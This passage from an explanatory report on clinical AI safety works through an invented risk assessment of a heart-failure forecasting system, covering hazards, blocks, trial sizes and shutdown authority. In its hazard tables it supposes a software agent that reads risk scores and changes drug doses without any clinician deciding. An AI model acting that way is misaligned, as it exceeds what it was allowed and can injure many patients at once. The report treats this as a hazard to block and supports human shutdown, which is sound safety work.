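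ONC's reasons for the proposal included a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Doctors probably do ignore these disclosures most of the time, and it is unreasonable to expect them to read 31 entries during a ward round. But the hospital's validation team has more use for them. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label in its letter on the proposal. A buyer can benefit from reading a label just once, before choosing the product.

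Makers can keep publishing this information, and hospitals can demand it in their contracts. A large hospital group has the bargaining power to do so, but a small rural hospital may not. The FDA's non-binding guidance recommends similar disclosures for software whose makers seek exemption from device law.

### Can procedures adapt where software cannot?

Defenders of procedures argue that a manufacturer cannot design for every hospital. One hospital has nurses who visit patients at home, another has only a phone line, and a third treats mostly people with cancer. The sepsis model's uneven results support this argument. A local committee can change an alert threshold within a week, while a software update may take months. Procedures can also cover things that software can't, such as a treatment rule written on a whiteboard.

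This is a good reason to have both technical and procedural blocks. Technical blocks depend on procedures too, because someone has to decide which programs may read the scores. The contrast is also becoming less sharp. Epic says its current sepsis model has built-in features for adapting it to each site. But people who can adapt a rule to local needs can also bend it when beds are short or a manager sets a target. Where the harm could be severe and the software can prevent it, the hospital should not rely on a rule alone.

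The surveys count procedures without linking them to what happened to patients. Hospitals that monitor their tools may also have more money and staff, so comparing their outcomes with those of other hospitals would not show whether monitoring improved them. A better test would be to take a group of hospitals that all plan to add a procedure, such as a monthly audit with a suspension rule, and randomly choose which start first.

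Serious injuries are too rare to be the main outcome of such a test. To detect a drop from 1 in 5,000 discharges to 1 in 10,000 with 80% power, researchers would need about 235,000 discharges in each arm, which a hospital group with 20,000 a year would take nearly 12 years to accumulate. They could instead count patients who lost their follow-up because of a falsely low forecast. Detecting a drop in these cases from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000 would take about 23,500 discharges in each arm, and more to allow for differences between hospitals. Reviewers who don't know which hospitals had the procedure would have to identify the cases from the logs and from records that arrived later, since staff would report only some of them.

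## A worked risk assessment of one hypothetical system

A hospital considering such a system has to estimate the risks beforehand, decide which to accept, and check its estimates once the system is running, because it cannot wait 12 years to count rare injuries. The hospital in this example discharges 4,000 adults with heart failure a year. The hospital, its system and every figure about them are invented.

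The system forecasts events in each patient's next year, including admissions, kidney failure and death, and lists causal hypotheses about the patient's drugs. In the maker's original design, both appear on the ward screen while a doctor prepares the discharge, and the software copies the risk scores into a hospital database every hour.

### Guidance on machine learning

The team would start from ISO 14971 and the guidance on applying it to machine learning. The best-known guide is AAMI/BSI 34971, from the British Standards Institution (BSI) and the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body. BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023) leaves the standard's process unchanged and adds hazards that machine learning creates or increases. For example, a model may detect a correlation where people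 need a cause. The guide illustrates this with image software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow behind the wolves. It also warns that a system can amplify an error until it harms patients on a large scale, and that teams may miss hazards because they have little experience with similar devices. According to AAMI (2023), the FDA had recognised the 2022 report on which the guide is based.

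In June 2026 ISO published its own specification, ISO/TS 24971-2. NSF's review, *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), says the specification builds on the 2023 guide and praises the specification's table of 15 example hazards. But ISO (2026) excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. A trajectory model generates simulated futures event by event, so the exclusion probably covers it. NSF calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky", because generative models also meet the specification's definition of machine learning, and expects makers of borderline devices to decide whether it applies and justify their decision. The 2023 guide's scope has no such exclusion. A maker could reasonably follow that guide, use hazards from the newer table, and record its reasons for doing so.

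NSF points out that the specification mentions sample sizes and limits for declining performance but gives no numbers for them, so the maker and the hospital have to work them out.

The final draft that ISO (2026) put to a vote in February recommends a risk team that understands machine learning, hospital computing, software testing, usability and the clinical workflow. This hospital should add a pharmacist and a statistician trained in causal inference, because the system's outputs include claims about drugs.

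### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

The team extends the earlier statement about readmission forecasts to cover the whole system:

The system helps ward doctors and heart-failure nurses find adults with heart failure who may need more than the usual follow-up in the year after discharge. These clinicians may use it to add calls, visits and tests. It is not for patients on dialysis or with a transplanted heart. The causal hypotheses are for researchers choosing what to study. Nobody may use any output to reduce care or to start, stop or change a drug.

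It then lists what busy people could be expected to do anyway:

- A doctor cancels a clinic visit because the forecast is low.
- A doctor withholds a heart-failure drug because the forecast is low.
- A doctor stops a drug because of a causal hypothesis.
- A manager orders the same treatment for everyone above a certain risk.
- A programmer lets another program read the scores and place orders.
- A nurse uses the forecast for a patient on dialysis because the screen shows one.

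The last misuse has a simple remedy, which is for the software to show nothing for patients on dialysis.

### The hazards

Safety engineers look for hazards by asking the same questions about each part of a system. In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) applied this method to software that helps clinicians diagnose disease. They asked what could go wrong if the software or the clinician failed to act, acted wrongly, acted at the wrong time, or acted for too short or too long a time. They found 12 unsafe actions and 22 scenarios that could lead to them, and argue that ISO 14971 does not fully capture the risks that arise when clinicians and software work together.

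Their questions also apply to a forecast. If the forecast is missing, a sick patient may go home without extra follow-up. If it is wrong, it may understate the patient's risk. If it stays on the screen too long, it will not reflect this morning's kidney test.

The closest published analysis is *What's my role?* (Ryan and colleagues, 2024), which concerns software that predicts complications of diabetes over six months. It lists possible failures with a remedy for each. For wrong or unclear predictions, the remedies fall mostly to the clinician, who should talk to the patient, consult the software's explanation and put her own expertise first. Ryan and colleagues warn that this may overload clinicians and make them a "liability sink", carrying the risk of errors that other people introduced. The hospital's team therefore does not count a doctor's check as a safeguard until someone has measured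 how many errors it catches.

The table shows the team's estimates for the original design. "Serious" means an emergency admission or lasting injury, and "critical" means the patient could die. The last column is the number of patients put in danger each year multiplied by the chance of at least serious injury. If the danger arises only in some years, this figure is also multiplied by the chance that it arises in a given year.

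| Hazard | Cause | Harm | Severity | Expected injuries a year (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong low-risk forecast | The record lacks admissions to other hospitals, and the doctor cuts follow-up | Fluid in the lungs at home | Critical | 24 × 1/10 = 2.4 |
| Missed prompt | The forecast ran before the last kidney test, and the doctor relied on the system to flag problems | Kidney injury | Serious | 40 × 1/100 = 0.4 |
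| Forecast under current care used to withhold a drug | The low risk assumes treatment that the doctor then decides against | Worsening heart failure | Critical | 30 × 1/20 = 1.5 |
| Hypothesis acted on as fact | Confounding makes a helpful drug look harmful, and the doctor stops it | Fluid in the lungs | Critical | 20 × 1/10 = 2.0 |
| Threshold that becomes a treatment rule | A manager orders extra diuretic above a set risk | Kidney injury | Serious | 1/5 × 300 × 1/100 = 0.6 |
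| Another program turns outputs into orders | A software agent reads the scores and changes doses | Injury to many patients at once | Critical | 1/20 × 500 × 1/25 = 1.0 |
| Poor performance in one group | Patients from a rural district get most of their care outside the network | Fluid in the lungs at home | Critical | 12 × 1/10 = 1.2, already counted in the first row |

The total is 7.9 injuries a year. Many assessors would instead place each hazard on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of severity, which *Improving safety claims in digital health interventions* describes as typical for health software. A grid is quicker to fill in, but its cells cannot be added up or compared with the system's benefits.

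The software agent would cause an average of one injury a year, but it would injure nobody in 19 years out of 20 and about 20 people in the other year. The hospital should take this hazard more seriously than its average alone would justify.

The estimates also leave out how hard a fault is to notice. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* uses a method that multiplies scores for occurrence, severity and difficulty of detection. A faulty prediction from an unreliable model scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. A wrong treatment decision caused by poor decision support scores 3 × 10 × 4 = 120, because staff are more likely to notice it. These scores are crude, but they are a good reason to test first for errors that nobody on the ward would see, such as a falsely low forecast.

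### Extra and avoided wrong decisions

The 24 patients in the table's first row come from a short calculation. With N patients, a share e of misleading outputs, and wrong-decision rates of f with a misleading output and d without it,

extra wrong decisions = N × e × (f − d).

Here a wrong decision means planning too little follow-up. The team counts a forecast as misleading if rerunning the model after records arrive from other hospitals at least doubles the risk shown on the screen.

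The formula subtracts d because doctors also make mistakes without the software. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reports 20,079 hazardous recommendations by the AI Clinician, the sepsis program, compared with 21,489 hazardous decisions by doctors in the same situations.

Suppose 2% of forecasts are misleading, and that doctors working alone would plan too little follow-up for 10% of the patients concerned. In two of the experiments with wrong AI advice, clinicians who had been right gave up their answer about a third of the time. If the ward doctors do the same, and those who were already wrong stay wrong, then

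f = 0.10 + 0.90 × 1/3 = 0.40,

and the number of extra wrong decisions is

4,000 × 0.02 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 24.

Correct forecasts prevent some wrong decisions. If they lower the rate of wrong decisions from 10% to 9%, the number avoided is

4,000 × 0.98 × (0.10 − 0.09) ≈ 39.

The system would therefore lead to about 15 fewer wrong decisions a year. The result depends heavily on e and f:

| Misleading forecasts (e) | f = 25% | f = 40% | f = 70% |
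|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34 fewer | 28 fewer | 16 fewer |
| 2% | 27 fewer | 15 fewer | 9 more |
| 5% | 8 fewer | 22 more | 82 more |

With f at 40%, the system does more harm than good if more than about 3.2% of its forecasts are misleading. A small test could not rule this out. If reviewers checked 500 forecasts and found 10 misleading, the true share could be from about 1% to 3.7%, so the system could lead to anything from 28 fewer wrong decisions to 6 more.

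Wrong decisions also differ in how much harm they do. A falsely low forecast, by definition, concerns a patient whose real risk is much higher. Suppose 1 in 10 of the extra wrong decisions leads to serious injury, but 1 in 20 of the avoided ones would have. The system would then cause 2.4 injuries a year and prevent 2.0, a slight net increase even though it reduces the number of wrong decisions.

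The average also combines two groups with very different risks. The 400 patients from the rural district receive half of the 80 misleading forecasts, a rate of 10%, compared with 1.1% for the other 3,600. The system causes 12 extra wrong decisions in each group, but it prevents only about 4 among the rural patients, compared with about 36 among the others. The hospital should withhold forecasts for the rural patients until it can obtain their outside records.

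### Blocks and how to test them

In the calculation, most of the benefit comes from forecasts of high risk that lead staff to add follow-up, and the injuries come from forecasts of low risk that lead them to cut it. The team therefore asks the maker to change the display so that it flags only the 20% of patients at highest risk and shows no figure for anyone else.

| Hazard | Main block | Test of the block | Expected injuries a year afterwards (invented) |
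|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong low-risk forecast | The screen shows flags for high risk and no low figures | Doctors plan discharges for simulated patients, with flags or with no system, and the software fails to flag some who need it | 0.2 |
| Missed prompt | The software reruns the forecast after every new result | Engineers enter 100 late kidney results in a test copy and check that each one triggers a new forecast | 0.4 |
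| Forecast under current care used to withhold a drug | The same screen, which gives no low figure to act on | A pharmacist checks whether doctors start fewer heart-failure drugs in unflagged patients than before launch | 0.2 |
| Hypothesis acted on as fact | Hypotheses appear only in a research workspace and describe groups | An auditor tries to open the workspace with ward logins, and a pharmacist looks for stopped drugs that match recent hypotheses | 0.1 |
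| Threshold that becomes a treatment rule | Each flag has one approved action, a nurse's call within three days | An analyst looks for a jump in diuretic orders at the cut-off for a flag | 0.3 |
| Another program turns outputs into orders | The system has no connection to order entry, and only listed programs can read the scores | A security tester tries to read scores from an unlisted program and to place an order | 0.02 |
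| Poor performance in one group | The software withholds flags for patients whose outside records are missing | An analyst checks that it does so for the rural patients, and compares errors across other groups | 0, but these patients get no benefit |

The first estimate assumes that doctors who see no reassuring number will wrongly cut follow-up for an extra 5% of the patients with misleading forecasts, instead of an extra 30%. With 40 such patients left, that is 2 extra wrong decisions and 0.2 injuries.

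A block can create a new risk, and ISO 14971 requires the maker to check for this. A doctor may assume that a patient without a flag is fine. The team expects this to double the number of missed prompts and the more frequent forecasts to halve it, so its estimate for missed prompts stays at 0.4. The flag is also a threshold, so the estimate for treatment rules falls only to 0.3.

The remaining hazards add up to about 1.2 injuries a year. If the flags keep four-fifths of the benefit for patients outside the rural district, they prevent about 1.4. The original design clearly fails, since it causes 7.9 injuries and prevents 2.0, but the new one passes by a margin too small to trust. If missed prompts caused 0.7 injuries instead of 0.4, the new design would cause more injuries than it prevents. These figures justify a trial on some wards, but not yet use throughout the hospital.

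The maker would still have its legal duties even if the result were much better. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) considers software that prioritizes scans for a radiologist, and concludes that the software remains high-risk under EU law even if its measured residual risk is low.

### How the four views would score the same hazard

Much of this scoring depends on judgements about which people disagree. Consider the software agent that changes diuretic doses, with an expected one injury a year. Someone proposes to keep the connection but make a doctor release each order. Holders of the four views might score the proposal like this:

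| View | Injuries a year with the doctor's release (invented) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician's review is the main safeguard | 0.2 | Doctors will catch 80% of the wrong orders |
| A forecast should not guide treatment unless built to | 0.9 | Doctors will catch obvious mistakes, but an ordinary forecast cannot tell them whether the dose will help |
| The software itself must prevent misuse | 0.5 | Releasing an order takes one tap, so half of the wrong orders will get through |
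| Some decisions should be handed to software | 0.2, plus the harm done by waiting | Each order waits until a doctor is free |

An experiment with planted wrong orders could settle whether 0.2 or 0.5 is closer. It would not settle whether 0.9 is right, because the people judging the planted orders would also need to know which doses help, which requires a trial of the dosing rule. The hospital would lose little by removing the connection, and doing so lowers the estimate to 0.02, so it does not need to resolve the disagreement first.

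The fourth view would lead to a different answer if the agent ordered kidney tests, since an unnecessary test does little harm and a late one may do a lot. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes limits under which software may act alone only where it meets a reliability level fixed in advance, and a person reviews the remaining "Gray Zone" cases. A supporter of this view could ask the hospital to let the agent order tests in the clearest cases. The causal hypotheses would not qualify, because nobody has measured how often they are right.

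There would be much less argument about the nurse's call, which only adds to current care.

### Launch, restriction and shutdown

The hospital should write all its criteria, like the suspension rule, before it sees any results, as ISO's draft advises for a model's acceptance criteria. After a silent run, the system may go live on half of the wards, chosen at random, if:

- reviewers find no more than 40 misleading forecasts among 2,000, and no more than 10 among 200 in any large patient group that will receive flags;
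- in the simulated discharges, doctors using the flags wrongly cut follow-up at most 5 percentage points more often than doctors without the system, after allowing for chance (this takes about 450 decisions in each group, all about patients whom the software wrongly failed to flag);
- the security tester cannot place an order or read the scores from an unlisted program;
- the heart-failure nurses have time for the calls.

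The last condition matters because, as *From model failure to system harm* points out, even a technically correct recommendation can cause harm if its threshold produces more calls than the responding service can handle. Once every ward uses the system, flagging a fifth of 3,600 patients means about 14 calls a week.

A silent run cannot show how staff will behave. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* separates tests on stored data from tests in a live or nearly live workflow, and notes that many failures of healthcare AI have had organisational causes. The system's one-year forecasts also take a year to check, so the hospital would launch with results for the first few months of each forecast and review the rest later.

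The trial on half of the wards could reveal a large harm but could not prove the small benefit that the team expects. Detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 10% to 9.3% would take about 28,000 patients in each group, and this hospital could enroll 1,800 a year. The hospital would have to pool its results with other hospitals, and if none will join, it has a good reason not to launch.

Once the system is live, the hospital restricts it if some problems appear. If clinic visits among unflagged patients fall by more than 5 points in a quarter, the hospital hides the flags from ward doctors and sends them only to the nurses who make the calls. With about 360 unflagged patients a quarter on the trial wards, chance would usually move the figure by about 2 points. If misleading forecasts exceed 5% in any patient group, the software stops flagging patients in that group. The hospital also restricts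 the system if spot checks show that staff no longer know what a flag means. *Flight rules for clinical AI* takes this idea from aviation, where pilots who lose track of what the automation is doing reduce the level of automation step by step.

Other events should shut the system down at once:

- The system's output leads to a drug order that no clinician decided on.
- A patient dies or nearly dies, and a first review finds that an output probably contributed and could do so again.
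- The maker changes the model without telling the hospital.
- The log stops recording who saw which flag.

A planned model change needs a new silent run, and the hospital should keep the old version available. NSF says that, under the new ISO specification, the risk plan should define when to retrain a model and when to return to an earlier version.

The medical director can approve the launch only if the clinical safety officer agrees in writing. The safety officer and the head of the heart-failure service can each restrict the system. Either the safety officer or the senior doctor on call at night can shut it down alone, without asking the maker or a manager. Only a committee that includes the safety officer, a pharmacist, a heart-failure nurse and a patient can restart it, and the person who championed the purchase has no vote. Stopping the system should be easier than restarting it, because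 a wrongful shutdown means patients miss some phone calls for a few days, while leaving a faulty system running could injure them.
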